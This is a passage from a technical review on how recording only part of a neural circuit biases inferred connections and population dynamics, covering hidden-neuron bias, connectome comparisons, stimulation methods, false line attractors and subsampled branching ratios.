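so $w_A = 0.5$ and $w_h = 0.75$. The true weight from A to B is still zero. A straight line in $h$ cannot represent the threshold, but A's activity is a good sign that $h$ has crossed it, so A helps the regression predict B. If the researcher used $g(h)$ in place of $h$, the weight on A would be zero.

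The false weight grows with the correlation between A and B. If the noise has variance $v$, the correlation is $2/(2+v)$ and the false weight is $1/(1+2v)$. As $v$ falls from 4.5 to 0.05, the correlation rises from 0.31 to 0.98 and the false weight rises from 0.10 to 0.91. Strong connections make many neurons highly correlated, which is why a mismatch causes such large errors in strongly recurrent networks.

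Das and Fiete propose collecting data far from equilibrium, before the network has settled into its usual activity. An experimenter would briefly suppress the network and then record what happens just after releasing it. A simple linear network illustrates the benefit. Let $x_{t+1} = Wx_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, where $W$ contains the weights and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the network starts from silence, then $x_1 = \varepsilon_1$ and $x_2 = W\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$, which gives

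$$\text{Cov}(x_2, x_1) = \sigma^2 W.$$

The covariances between one step and the next are proportional to the weights. Once the network has been running for a long time, they are instead

$$\text{Cov}(x_{t+1}, x_t) = WC, \qquad C = \sigma^2\big(I + WW^\top + W^2(W^2)^\top + \dots\big).$$

Here $C$ contains the covariances built up among the neurons through paths of every length. To recover $W$, an algorithm has to divide out $C$, and this step can fail if the algorithm's model is wrong. Just after silence, there is almost nothing to divide out. In this idealised network, the first equation holds even for a partial recording if the experimenter also silences the hidden neurons, because those neurons have not yet had time to drive anything.

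Medical Xpress quotes Das and Fiete as expecting that, with enough data of this kind, simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated algorithms do at equilibrium. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) says that with a simple suppressive signal, experimenters would not have to stimulate and track neurons individually. Das and Fiete are more cautious in their paper's abstract, writing that the approach "might ameliorate inference bias".

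Chen and Yang (2026), in *Inferring effective neuronal circuits via network flux counting*, found a related weakness in generalized linear models, which became less accurate in a simulated three-neuron circuit when connections were strong. Large excitatory and inhibitory inputs cancelled, so many combinations of weights fitted the data about equally well. Chen and Yang instead count how often a neuron starts firing in each combination of the other neurons' states. This method worked better in the small circuit. It also gave the right signs in a five-neuron circuit when they hid two neurons whose connections were about half as strong as the observed ones. It did less well in a network of 100 neurons. Among pairs for which two versions of the method agreed, it found the correct sign for 91% of inhibitory connections but only 36% of excitatory ones, because it tended to estimate couplings as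 negative.

In *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a larger network of 512 neurons, grouped into 64 modules, and inferred its connections from the spikes of all the neurons. Their method scored every possible connection by how much one neuron's past activity helped to predict another's activity. With the strictest of three thresholds and the most favourable settings for excitation and noise, 43% to 53% of the inferred connections were real, depending on axon length. Random guessing would have been right 1% to 4% of the time.

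The same wiring produced better or worse maps depending on the network's activity. Inference generally worked best when activity fell between synchronised bursts across the whole network and firing dominated by noise. Each simulation lasted only 200 seconds, so limited data probably caused some of the errors, but hidden neurons caused none of them. Unsuitable models, strong correlations and short recordings are therefore sources of error as well as missing neurons.

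### Checking against synapses in a dish

Donner, Bartram and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble learning and ground-truth validation of synaptic connectivity inferred from spike trains*, tested inference on living neurons. They grew cortical neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and recorded their spikes for about three hours. They then attached a fine glass electrode to one cell and measured the currents flowing into it while the chip recorded the other neurons. If a current reliably followed a neuron's spikes, they counted that neuron as connected to the cell. Across three cells, they found 26 connections out of 131 possible.

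The team then tried to find the same connections from the three-hour spike recordings alone. One method used smoothed cross-correlograms, which count how often one neuron's spikes follow another's at each delay. A second fitted a generalized linear model to the cross-correlograms. A third, transfer entropy, measures how much one neuron's past spikes reduce uncertainty about another's next spikes. They also trained a small artificial neural network on simulated circuits to combine the results of six methods.

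| Method | Connections inferred | Correct | Share of the 26 found | Share of inferred connections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed cross-correlogram | 53 | 23 | 88% | 43% |
| Transfer entropy | 38 | 16 | 62% | 42% |
| Model fitted to cross-correlograms | 39 | 14 | 54% | 36% |
| Combination of six methods | 26 | 17 | 65% | 65% |

About 20% of the pairs were connected, so all of these methods did better than chance, but most of the connections found by the three individual methods were false. The combined method produced far fewer false connections but missed a third of the real ones. The percentages are uncertain because they come from only three cells. The reference connections are also estimates. Donner and colleagues tested the procedure used to identify them on simulated data and found it reliable under many conditions, but less reliable when neurons fired rarely or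 together.

### Checking against a wiring map

Nearly every synapse in the worm *C. elegans* has been mapped, so inferred connections can be compared with the map. Kinger and colleagues made this comparison, and the proof behind their method shows how hidden neurons bias its estimates. The method estimates a "score" for each neuron at each moment, which is how steeply the log-probability of the network's activity changes as that neuron's activity changes. If every neuron is observed, the average product of one neuron's score and another's later score gives the influence of the first on the second, up to a scaling by the noise and a change of sign.

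If some neurons are hidden, each observed neuron's score becomes an average over everything the hidden neurons might have been doing. The product of two averages generally differs from the average of the products, and the difference is a covariance:

$$\tilde{M} = M_{OO} - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(s_{\text{later}},\, s_{\text{earlier}} \mid \text{observed activity})\big].$$

Here $\tilde{M}$ is the estimate from the observed neurons, $M_{OO}$ is the part of the full answer that concerns them, and $s$ is their scores in the full network. The bias is large when uncertainty about the hidden neurons affects both scores in a related way. Calculating the bias requires the full scores, which depend on the hidden neurons, so an experimenter could not use the formula to correct for it.

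For the comparison with the wiring, Kinger and colleagues combined matching neurons on the left and right sides, which left 80 per recording. They compared several methods against the map of synapses and against an atlas of how neurons respond when experimenters activate other neurons with light. The scores below give the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real connection above a randomly chosen absent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

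| Method | Synapse map | Activation atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Kinger and colleagues' method | 0.581 | 0.637 |
| Correlation | 0.576 | 0.596 |
| Correlation with a time lag | 0.568 | 0.571 |
| Granger causality | 0.548 | 0.602 |
| Graphical lasso | 0.516 | 0.533 |

Granger causality tests whether one neuron's past improves predictions of another, and the graphical lasso finds correlations that remain after accounting for all the other recorded neurons. None of the methods came close to recovering the wiring, and the new method barely beat plain correlation at separating real connections from absent ones. It was better at ranking connection strengths, with a rank correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.11 for plain correlation, but it had scored 0.83 on a simulated network of 20 neurons.

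Hidden neurons can explain only part of this gap. The microscope took four images per second, so a signal could cross several synapses between images. The synapse map also leaves out chemical signals that spread outside synapses. All five methods agreed better with the activation atlas than with the synapse map, though sometimes only slightly. This would be expected if the methods partly recover effective coupling, since activating a neuron also affects others through indirect paths.

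Wiring maps also contain errors. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares maps of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. Two versions of one fly's map, made at different stages of proofreading, differed by 0.104 on the study's measure of distance. Two programs for detecting synapses in another fly's brain produced maps that differed by 0.090. These differences are nearly as large as those between several pairs of flies, which ranged from 0.108 to 0.125. Some disagreement between inferred connections and a map may therefore come from errors in the map.

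Similar tests in mammals are becoming possible. According to *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026), a public dataset from mouse visual cortex includes both activity and wiring for about 12,000 excitatory neurons.

### Recording every pair in turn

An experimenter who cannot record all the neurons at once can keep changing which ones to record. Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, named their version of this approach after shotgun sequencing, in which geneticists reconstruct a genome from many short, overlapping pieces. Like the methods for pooling sessions described earlier, their method requires every pair of neurons to be recorded together often enough to estimate their covariance.

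Soudry and colleagues first simulated a difficult case with 50 neurons. Sixteen had no connections to one another but received shared input from the other 34. When they recorded only those 16, they inferred many false connections among them, even with 500 million time steps. When they instead recorded a random 16 of the 50 at each step, keeping the number of measurements the same, the false connections largely disappeared.

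The choice of subsets matters because a microscope that moves steadily across the tissue never captures distant neurons together. A random choice covers every pair, but switching subsets at every time step is impractical because researchers have to watch a neuron for a while to identify its spikes. Soudry and colleagues therefore suggest recording a random block of neurons for some time before moving to the next. They describe a microscope that could scan a volume of about 8,000 cells six times a second. Reliable inference needs at least 30 scans a second, which the microscope could reach by scanning a fifth of the cells at a time.

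The price is a longer experiment. If each neuron is in view for a fraction $p$ of the time, two randomly chosen neurons are in view together for about $p^2$ of it. The required recording time, $T$, therefore grows with the number of neurons, $N$, roughly as

$$T \propto \frac{N}{p^2}.$$

Recording 10% of the neurons at a time instead of 20% takes four times as long. In a simulation of 50 neurons lasting 5.5 hours, recording two at a time gave a correlation of 0.84 between inferred and true weights, with the wrong sign for four of the 448 real connections. In a harder test, on a network with 1,000 observed neurons, the method detected 99.9% of excitatory connections of about median strength with all of these neurons recorded at once, 35% with a fifth recorded at a time and 16% with a tenth.

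The method assumes that the choice of neurons is unrelated to their activity and that each neuron's chance of firing follows a particular function of its total input. When Soudry and colleagues simulated a different type of neuron, the inferred weights were wrong mainly by a common scaling factor. Das and Fiete's results give reason to doubt that the error would be as mild in a strongly recurrent network. Neurons outside the microscope's reach also remain hidden, however often the experimenter changes the recorded subset.

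Zhang and Takahashi applied the same principle on a larger scale, combining real recordings from 43 sessions in 12 laboratories to estimate the flow of signals among 50 areas of the mouse brain. Their strongest inferred links agreed well with an anatomical atlas of projections between areas, scoring about 0.9 on the measure used for the worm. This is much better than the worm results, but the task was different. A projection between two areas can contain many axons, so finding it does not require knowing which neurons connect to which.

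### Stimulating the network

Stimulation can separate a neuron's influence from common input. Suppose an experimenter adds a random signal, $z$, to A:

$$A_t = h_t + z_t + a_t, \qquad B_{t+1} = wA_t + h_t + b_{t+1}.$$

If every source has variance 1 and $h$ is hidden, regressing B on A gives a slope of $w + 1/3$. The experimenter knows $z$, however, and can calculate

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(z_t, B_{t+1})}{\text{Cov}(z_t, A_t)} = \frac{w}{1} = w.$$

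The hidden neuron drops out because it is unrelated to $z$, which statisticians call an instrumental variable. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* applies this idea to a simulation of a whole fly brain, with light as the source of the random signal. The estimates approached the true connections, whereas ordinary regression was biased. But each neuron might affect a vast number of others, so the estimates improved very slowly. Using the fly's wiring map as an initial guess made the method orders of magnitude more efficient. Enough data would still correct the estimates if the map was wrong.

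The calculation works only if $z$ reaches B through A alone. Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, point out that light spread over a wide area usually activates many neurons, any of which could affect B. Stimulation then creates a new source of common input. A narrow beam avoids this problem, but a direct connection still looks the same as a relayed signal that arrives in the same time step.

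Too much stimulation can also make the estimates worse. In networks of 12 simulated neurons driven by an internal rhythm, Simeon found that without stimulation, inference failed when each session included two-thirds or more of the neurons. The rhythm alone didn't make the neurons vary in enough different ways to separate their effects. Moderate random stimulation reduced the error from more than 4 to about 0.03, but strong stimulation increased it again.

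### Using the wiring as a constraint

A wiring map shows which neurons are connected, but often not how strongly or whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested whether activity data could supply these details. They used a simulated larval zebrafish that swims in response to moving patterns. Its visual circuit has 36 units, each representing a population of neurons, and they knew every unit's connections and activity. A language model wrote and repeatedly revised programs to predict the activity.

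The best program predicted new data for familiar patterns far more accurately than standard forecasting methods, but its connections were wrong. It largely missed the inputs to one group of units and relied on nonexistent connections within that group. Its predictions were much worse when the fish saw a new type of pattern.

Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with information about the circuit's structure, including which connections existed. The error in the best program's connections was more than 30 times smaller, and the program performed much better on the new pattern. Some of this improvement was guaranteed, since this information ruled out the false connections within the group. But the program also recovered the signs and relative strengths of the real connections, which it had not been given.

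Knowing the circuit's input was also essential. When Lueckmann and colleagues set the visual input to zero, even the circuit's true equations predicted its activity less accurately than a simple average of past activity. Failing to record sensory input can therefore make a correct model look worse than a simple average. The team observed all 36 units in these tests and left partial recordings to future work. They expect to try the approach on a real zebrafish once a synapse map is available for a fish whose brain activity has already been recorded.

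## Does recording a subset also distort the dynamics of the population?

A map with many wrong connections might still describe the behaviour of the whole population correctly. Neuroscientists often care more about that behaviour than about any single synapse. They want to know, for example, how long a circuit can hold a memory, or how far the effects of one spike spread. Because thousands of neurons take part in such activity, a sample of them sometimes shows traces of it. But a sample can also make a passing signal look like a stable memory, or make activity that spreads widely appear to die out at once.

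### Two ways to hold a memory

In simple network models, the activity of an isolated neuron decays quickly after an input, falling to about 37% of its starting value after one time constant $\tau$. A network can retain information about the input for much longer, and theorists have two leading proposals for how.

One is the line attractor. An attractor is a state or set of states towards which a network's activity settles and where it can persist. In a line attractor, these states form a line. The neurons excite one another just enough to offset the decay in each neuron's activity, so when an input moves the network's activity along the line, it stays at its new position. That position is a running total of past inputs.

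The other is the feedforward chain, in which activity does not sustain itself. Each stage passes the signal to the next, and the memory lasts until the signal leaves the final stage.

The same equation describes both:

$$\tau\,\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + Bx + \text{input}.$$

Here $x$ is the activity of all the neurons and $B$ contains the weights. Multiplying certain patterns of activity, called eigenvectors, by $B$ only scales them, by a factor called the eigenvalue $\lambda$. Such a pattern decays with a time constant of $\tau/(1-\lambda)$, which is 1,000$\tau$ if $\lambda = 0.999$. If $\lambda = 1$, the pattern never decays.

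A line attractor has one eigenvalue very close to 1, and the others are much smaller. It needs precise tuning, because lowering that eigenvalue from 1 by 0.1% turns a permanent memory into one that fades over 1,000$\tau$. A chain tolerates small errors in its weights, but a longer memory requires more stages. A chain of $D$ neurons can hold a signal for roughly $D\tau$, even though all of its eigenvalues are zero. The eigenvalues don't reflect this memory because it comes from one pattern feeding another. Mathematicians call networks of this kind non-normal. In a normal network, which includes any network whose weights are the same in both directions, each eigenvector pattern affects only itself.

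### Fitting a student to part of a teacher

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested whether a partial recording is enough to tell these two circuits apart. They built a 500-neuron version of each, and both could keep a running total of a varying input. They recorded 25 neurons (5%) from each circuit, the "teacher", and fitted a "student" model to the recordings. The student received the teacher's exact input and had five latent variables, which are unmeasured quantities whose changes account for the activity of all the recorded neurons.

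Neuroscientists fit student models like this to recordings from an animal, then analyse the model's dynamics as a stand-in for those of the real circuit. Several groups have used such models to propose that line attractors underlie aggression or reward tracking.

Both students matched their teacher's recorded activity very well, and both looked like line attractors. One common test compares the time constants of a model's slowest and second-slowest patterns:

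$$\text{line attractor score} = \log_2\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_2}.$$

Researchers usually take a score above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both students scored more than 6, so each one's slowest pattern lasted over 64 times as long as its next slowest. Inferring a line attractor from these scores was correct for the first teacher but wrong for the chain.

A student model with five variables is too small to contain a long chain, so it can produce slow activity only with an eigenvalue close to 1.

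### How a hidden neuron becomes a false memory

Qian and colleagues then analysed a simpler case in which they could calculate the student's weights exactly. The student has one unit for each recorded neuron, independent noise of equal strength drives every neuron in the teacher, and the recording is infinitely long. The student's matrix is then

$$\hat{A} = PBSP^\top\,(PSP^\top + \rho I)^{-1}.$$

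$P$ selects the recorded neurons, $S$ is the covariance matrix of the teacher's activity, and $\rho$ is a small penalty on large weights. With no penalty and every neuron recorded, $P$ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to $\hat{A} = BSS^{-1} = B$, so the student recovers the teacher exactly.

For a partial recording, one can divide $B$ and $S$ into blocks for observed neurons ($o$) and hidden neurons ($h$). With $\rho = 0$, the formula becomes

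$$\hat{A} = B_{oo} + B_{oh}\,S_{ho}\,S_{oo}^{-1}.$$

The first term contains the true weights among the observed neurons. The second is the weights from hidden neurons multiplied by how well the observed neurons predict the hidden ones, which is the same form as the non-systematic error that Dunn and Battistin derived for on-off units. The student's weights among the observed neurons therefore also account for any hidden input that those neurons can predict.

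A chain of two neurons is enough to produce a false memory. Neuron 1 drives neuron 2 with weight $w$, and the experimenter records only neuron 2. If the noise gives neuron 1 a variance of 1, the covariance between the two neurons is $w/2$ and the variance of neuron 2 is $1 + w^2/2$. Neuron 2 has no connection to itself, but the student gives it one with a weight of

$$\hat{A} = w \times \frac{w/2}{1 + w^2/2} = \frac{w^2}{2 + w^2}.$$

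With $w = 1$, the false weight is 1/3 and the student's time constant is 1.5$\tau$. With $w = 10$, the false weight is 0.98 and the time constant is 51$\tau$. In the real circuit, no signal returns to neuron 2, so its effective coupling to itself is zero and the false weight comes entirely from omitted input.

A chain can also produce a large false weight if its links are weak but numerous. The following values come from applying the formula to chains with links of weight 1 when only the last neuron is recorded:

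| Neurons in the chain | False self-weight | Student's time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.5$\tau$ |
| 10 | 0.72 | 3.5$\tau$ |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11$\tau$ |
| 500 | 0.96 | 25$\tau$ |

The student correctly shows that the last neuron of a long chain changes slowly, but gives the wrong cause. The neuron changes slowly because its input has passed through many stages.

Qian and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. Suppose the experimenter records only the last $d$ neurons of a very long chain. The student correctly recovers the links among them. But the first of these $d$ neurons receives its input from a hidden neuron, and the student replaces that input with self-excitation. As the chain grows, the self-excitation weight approaches 1, and the student approaches a line attractor.

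### False planes and false oscillations

Low-rank networks can cause the same error as chains. Many models of the cortex use low-rank weights, which means that the network responds to only a few patterns of activity and produces only a few. A rank-2 network has two of each. Qian and colleagues chose teachers in which the patterns produced did not overlap with those that triggered them. Activity therefore passed from one pattern to another and then died away, much as in the two-neuron chain with a strong link. All the eigenvalues were again zero.

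They recorded 5% of the neurons in a rank-2 teacher and a rank-3 teacher. The rank-2 teacher's student appeared to have a line attractor, and the rank-3 teacher's student appeared to have a plane attractor, in which activity can persist anywhere on a two-dimensional surface. Both students reproduced the recorded activity almost perfectly. The theory predicts that unlimited data would add one more false slow direction in each case, so a longer recording would have made the error worse.

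These networks were linear, but real neurons' responses level off as input increases. When Qian and colleagues added this saturation, the students could make a further mistake. An eigenvalue above 1 would make a linear network's activity grow without limit, but saturation keeps the activity bounded. Some students therefore learned eigenvalues above 1 from teachers that had none, and produced self-sustaining oscillations. The teachers' activity would have died away without noise.

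To check whether the problem came from one fitting procedure, Qian and colleagues tried four: the method behind the matrix formula; CORNN, a fast algorithm designed for large recordings; backpropagation through time, the standard way to train recurrent networks; and FORCE, which adjusts the weights continually while the network runs. With 5% or 10% of the neurons recorded, all four produced students with the wrong attractors.

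A student trained by backpropagation on 10% of a teacher's neurons still overestimated the eigenvalues when Qian and colleagues gave it 200 extra units to represent the unrecorded neurons. The extra units allow the student to represent the right circuit, but the recorded activity doesn't force it to.

Qian and colleagues describe their simulations as proofs of concept. The simulations show that false attractors can occur even under favourable conditions, where the input is either known or purely random and the student's units follow the same rules as the teacher's. They do not estimate how often the line attractors reported in animals are false.

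### When the student is right

Partial recordings do not always create false memories. Qian and colleagues proved that, if the teacher is normal and the penalty $\rho$ is negligible, no pattern in the student lasts longer than the teacher's slowest pattern. For symmetric teachers, they proved the stronger result that the student's $k$-th largest eigenvalue is no larger than the teacher's $k$-th largest. A symmetric line attractor therefore still looks like a line attractor in the student, provided that it is close to perfect and involves neurons throughout the population.

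The time constant can nevertheless be far too short. Consider a teacher in which all the weights are equal, the largest eigenvalue is $1 - \varepsilon$ and the rest are zero. If the experimenter records a fraction $f$ of the neurons, the formula gives the student a slowest time constant of

$$\hat{\tau} = \tau\left[1 + f\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\right)\right].$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and $f$ = 0.05, this is 51$\tau$, while the true value is 1,000$\tau$. The score is still about 5.7, well above the threshold for a line attractor.

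The student of the two-neuron chain with $w = 10$ also happened to have a time constant of 51$\tau$, even though the chain has no pattern that lasts longer than $\tau$ and the line-attractor teacher has one that lasts for 1,000$\tau$. A slow pattern in a student is therefore weak evidence for a line attractor. The absence of a slow pattern is better evidence against a near-perfect, widely distributed line attractor, because such an attractor would normally produce one in the student.

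### How far activity spreads

The estimated spread of activity goes wrong in the opposite direction. When a neuron fires, it may cause others to fire, and those may cause still more. The branching ratio, $m$, is the average number of spikes that one spike directly triggers. If $A_t$ is the number of spikes in the whole network during time step $t$, the expected number in the next step is

$$\langle A_{t+1} \mid A_t \rangle = mA_t + h,$$

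where $h$ is the number of spikes caused by input from outside.

With $m$ = 0.98, one extra spike leads to an average of 0.98 spikes in the next step, $0.98^2$ in the step after that, and so on, for a total of $m/(1-m) = 49$. Outside input directly causes a fraction $1 - m$ of all spikes, or 2%. If $m$ is greater than 1, activity grows without limit. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether $m$ in the cortex is near 0, so that neurons fire almost independently, or at the "critical" value of 1, where a spike's effects can spread through the entire network.

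The usual way to estimate $m$ is to plot the activity in each time step against the activity in the previous one and measure the slope. This works if the experimenter records every neuron. In *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular*, Wilting and Priesemann (2019) simulated a network of 10,000 neurons with a true $m$ of 0.98. The slope was 0.21 when they sampled 50 neurons and 0.002 when they sampled one. Someone who took 0.21 as the true $m$ would conclude that an extra spike leads to only 0.27 others, and that outside input causes 79% of the activity.

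Wilting and Priesemann had already worked out the reason in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems* (2018). Suppose the experimenter detects each spike with probability $\alpha$. The observed count, $a_t$, is then $\alpha A_t$ on average, plus random scatter that depends on which spikes the electrodes happened to catch. This scatter is independent from one time step to the next, so it has no effect on the covariance between two different times:

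$$\text{Cov}(a_t, a_{t+k}) = \alpha^2\,\text{Cov}(A_t, A_{t+k}) = \alpha^2 m^k\,\text{Var}(A).$$

But the scatter does increase the variance of $a$. The slope at a lag of $k$ steps is the covariance divided by that variance, which gives

$$r_k = b\,m^k, \qquad b = \frac{\alpha^2\,\text{Var}(A)}{\text{Var}(a)}.$$

The factor $b$ equals 1 for a complete recording and is smaller for a partial one. Recording for longer gives a more precise estimate of $b\,m$ but does not bring $b\,m$ closer to $m$.

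The value of $b$ can be small. If $m$ = 0.9 and both the number of spikes each spike triggers and the number arriving from outside follow Poisson distributions, the variance of $A$ is $1/(1-m^2)$, or about 5.3, times its mean. The scatter adds $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times the mean of $A$ to the variance of $a$. This gives $b$ = 0.37 and a slope of 0.33 for $\alpha$ = 0.1, and $b$ = 0.05 and a slope of 0.045 for $\alpha$ = 0.01. Wilting and Priesemann's simulated networks gave similar slopes of 0.312 and 0.047.

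### Recovering the branching ratio

The derivation also provides a way to correct the error. The factor $b$ is unknown, but it is the same at every lag, so it cancels when one slope is divided by another:

$$\frac{r_2}{r_1} = \frac{b\,m^2}{b\,m} = m.$$

For the simulated network with $m$ = 0.98, the slopes should fall as follows:

| Lag | 50 neurons sampled | 1 neuron sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.00200 |
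| 2 | 0.206 | 0.00196 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.00167 |
| 50 | 0.078 | 0.00074 |

The numbers in the two columns differ by a factor of about 100, but in both columns they shrink by 2% per step. Neither calculation requires the size of the network or the fraction sampled.

In practice, two lags are not enough. The simulations lasted ten million steps, or about 11 hours, which would give each slope a standard error of about 0.0003. For a single neuron, the first two slopes differ by only 0.00004. Wilting and Priesemann therefore fit the curve $b\,m^k$ to many lags at once, a method they call multistep regression. It removes the bias but still needs enough data to overcome the noise.

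They tested the multistep method on measles reports from Germany. For measles, $m$ is the average number of people each patient infects. German reporting is nearly complete, and the usual and multistep methods gave the same estimate of $m$. When they discarded reports at random, the usual estimate fell sharply, while the multistep estimate stayed the same.

They then analysed recordings from the hippocampus of rats, the visual cortex of cats and the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. With time steps of 4 milliseconds, the estimates of $m$ ranged from 0.963 to 0.998. For 50 neurons in a cat, the usual method gave 0.271 and multistep regression gave 0.984. Multistep regression gave roughly the same estimate from random subsets of as few as about five of these neurons. By these estimates, the cortex is neither critical nor a collection of independent neurons. The effects of a spike typically fade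 over a few hundred milliseconds.

The method assumes that the recorded activity is proportional, on average, to the activity of the whole network, which may not be true if the electrodes sample an unusual group of neurons. It also assumes that the activity at each step depends only on the step before and on steady outside input. If these assumptions hold, the slopes decay exponentially, so testing for exponential decay is a partial check on them. Wilting and Priesemann found a good exponential fit in 14 of 21 recordings.

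For a more direct comparison, other researchers silenced the thalamus, which relays visual input to the cortex, in awake mice. They concluded that recurrent connections supplied about 72% of the excitation in one layer of visual cortex, where activity died away with a time constant of 12 milliseconds. Wilting and Priesemann point out that their model predicts $m = e^{-4/12} = 0.72$ from the time constant alone. The agreement supports the model, but 0.72 is far below 0.98, so $m$ may vary a great deal between brain areas and states.

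### Avalanches

Researchers have also tried to detect criticality from the sizes of neuronal avalanches, which are bursts of activity that spread from neuron to neuron and then stop. In a critical network, the sizes follow a power law, so the probability of an avalanche of $s$ spikes is proportional to $s^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is often about 1.5. If $m$ is below 1, very large avalanches are much rarer than a power law predicts.

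A partial recording makes avalanches look smaller and misses many of the small ones. If an experimenter detects 1% of spikes, an avalanche of 1,000 spikes appears to contain about ten, and an avalanche of ten goes undetected 90% of the time. Levina and Priesemann (2017), in *Subsampling scaling*, showed that an exponential distribution remains exponential under this kind of sampling, although its rate changes. A sampled power-law distribution still approaches a power law in its tail, but the probabilities of small avalanches deviate from it, so a critical network can fail the standard test because most of its neurons are not recorded.

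They proposed a correction for networks at or near criticality. If $p$ is the fraction of spikes detected, then

$$P(s) \approx p\,P_{\text{sub}}(ps),$$

where $P_{\text{sub}}$ is the observed distribution. Experimenters can use this as a test by discarding more and more of their recorded neurons and rescaling each result. The curves should coincide if the network is critical and separate if it is not. Levina and Priesemann applied the test to cultures of about 50,000 neurons, recorded at 58 sites. The curves coincided for mature cultures but not for young ones.

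Recording more of the tissue in less detail can distort the apparent dynamics more than recording a few individual neurons. *Sampling effects and measurement overlap can bias the inference of neuronal avalanches* (Pinheiro Neto, Spitzner and Priesemann, 2022) simulated 160,000 neurons and 64 electrodes, with $m$ set to 0.9, 0.98 or 0.999. When each electrode detected only the nearest neuron, the three networks produced different distributions, and only the one closest to criticality produced a power law. When each electrode averaged the activity of all the neurons around it, all three produced nearly the same power law. Neighbouring electrodes picked up many of the same neurons, which made their signals correlated regardless of the network's dynamics. This may explain why studies that use averaged signals tend to report criticality in living brains while studies of individual spikes usually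 do not.

### How many neurons are enough

Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, distinguish between reading out what a population represents at one moment and predicting how its activity will change. Earlier work suggests that a few thousand neurons can be enough for the readout. Prediction is harder, especially when a slow process emerges from fast neurons.

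They studied a simple model with one latent variable that can settle into either of two states, and asked how accurately an experimenter could estimate how fast it moves away from the midpoint between them. When the recorded neurons are a small part of the network,

$$\text{error} \propto \frac{\tau_{\text{latent}}}{\sqrt{N_{\text{obs}}}},$$

where $\tau_{\text{latent}}$ is the timescale of the latent variable and $N_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of neurons recorded. Halving the error takes four times as many neurons. Studying a process that is ten times slower, with the same accuracy, takes 100 times as many.

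In related simulations, Dinc and colleagues built networks from neurons with a time constant of about a millisecond. A thousand neurons could support a latent variable almost as fast as the neurons themselves, but a latent variable that lasted for seconds needed about a million neurons. They conclude that experimenters may need access to millions of neurons to predict a population's activity over several seconds. The exact number is uncertain because the scaling comes from a toy model, but the student models of Qian and colleagues also got slow dynamics wrong.

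Even a correctly measured property of the population may reveal little about its wiring. Activity in large recordings is often low-dimensional, meaning that the neurons vary together in only a few ways. Random connections may be enough to produce this, though some researchers see it as a sign of specially organised connections. In *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026) calculated the dimensionality of randomly connected networks and found that it matched recordings from primate motor cortex once they allowed for the short duration of real experiments. A typical reaching movement lasts about a second, only around ten times as long as the activity takes to lose its resemblance to its earlier state, so there is little time for more dimensions to appear. Recording more neurons during the same movement would not solve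 this problem.

### Why a good fit does not certify the mechanism

A student model can closely match the recorded activity and still work differently from the circuit that produced it. Researchers often choose the smallest number of latent variables that explains most of the variance, which makes this mismatch more likely. For Qian and colleagues' two memory circuits, that rule would select at most two variables. Fitting a model that small to the chain would wrongly indicate a line attractor, even if the experimenter had recorded every neuron.

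Matching new data is a stricter test, but it can also mislead. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) examines models trained to predict the responses of a single neuron, whose behaviour depends on hidden "gates" that control the flow of ions. Models with three latent variables had already achieved most of the reduction in prediction error, and researchers could read out the gates' state from them almost perfectly under familiar conditions. Under unfamiliar conditions, these models' score for recovering the gates was only 0.38. The score rose to 0.84 with six variables, although predictions had improved only gradually.

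Checking a model over longer periods can expose some errors. In the two-neuron chain with $w = 10$, the correlation between neuron 2's activity and its activity 5$\tau$ later is about 0.04, but the student's time constant of 51$\tau$ implies a correlation of 0.91. Larger students can match much more of the activity, so their errors may be harder to detect this way. Qian and colleagues also tried delay embedding, which reconstructs a system's dynamics from successive past measurements, but it did not appear to distinguish their two memory circuits.

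Qian and colleagues consider direct stimulation the best candidate for a conclusive test. If an experimenter briefly excites neuron 2 in the chain, the extra activity will decay with a time constant of $\tau$, not 51$\tau$. In the line attractor with 25 of 500 neurons recorded, if the experimenter pushes all 25 equally, about 95% of the push will decay with a time constant of $\tau$, while the remaining 5% will last for 1,000$\tau$. The student's prediction of 51$\tau$ is wrong in both cases, but only the line attractor produces the lasting remainder. This remainder could be difficult to detect in a noisy brain, and they leave open how precisely an experimenter would have to target the stimulation.

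Choosing stimulations carefully can greatly reduce how many an experiment needs. Müller, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics*, simulated 100 neurons whose activity followed three latent variables. Their new method repeatedly estimates which inputs most directly drive each of the three main patterns, then chooses among those inputs with equal probability. For a strongly non-normal network, it needed an average of 19 stimulations to reach the accuracy that random stimulation achieved after 1,000. The simulations assumed that all 100 neurons could be recorded and stimulated, so the reduction may be smaller when most of the circuit can't be.

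## What can a subset of units reveal about a whole layer?

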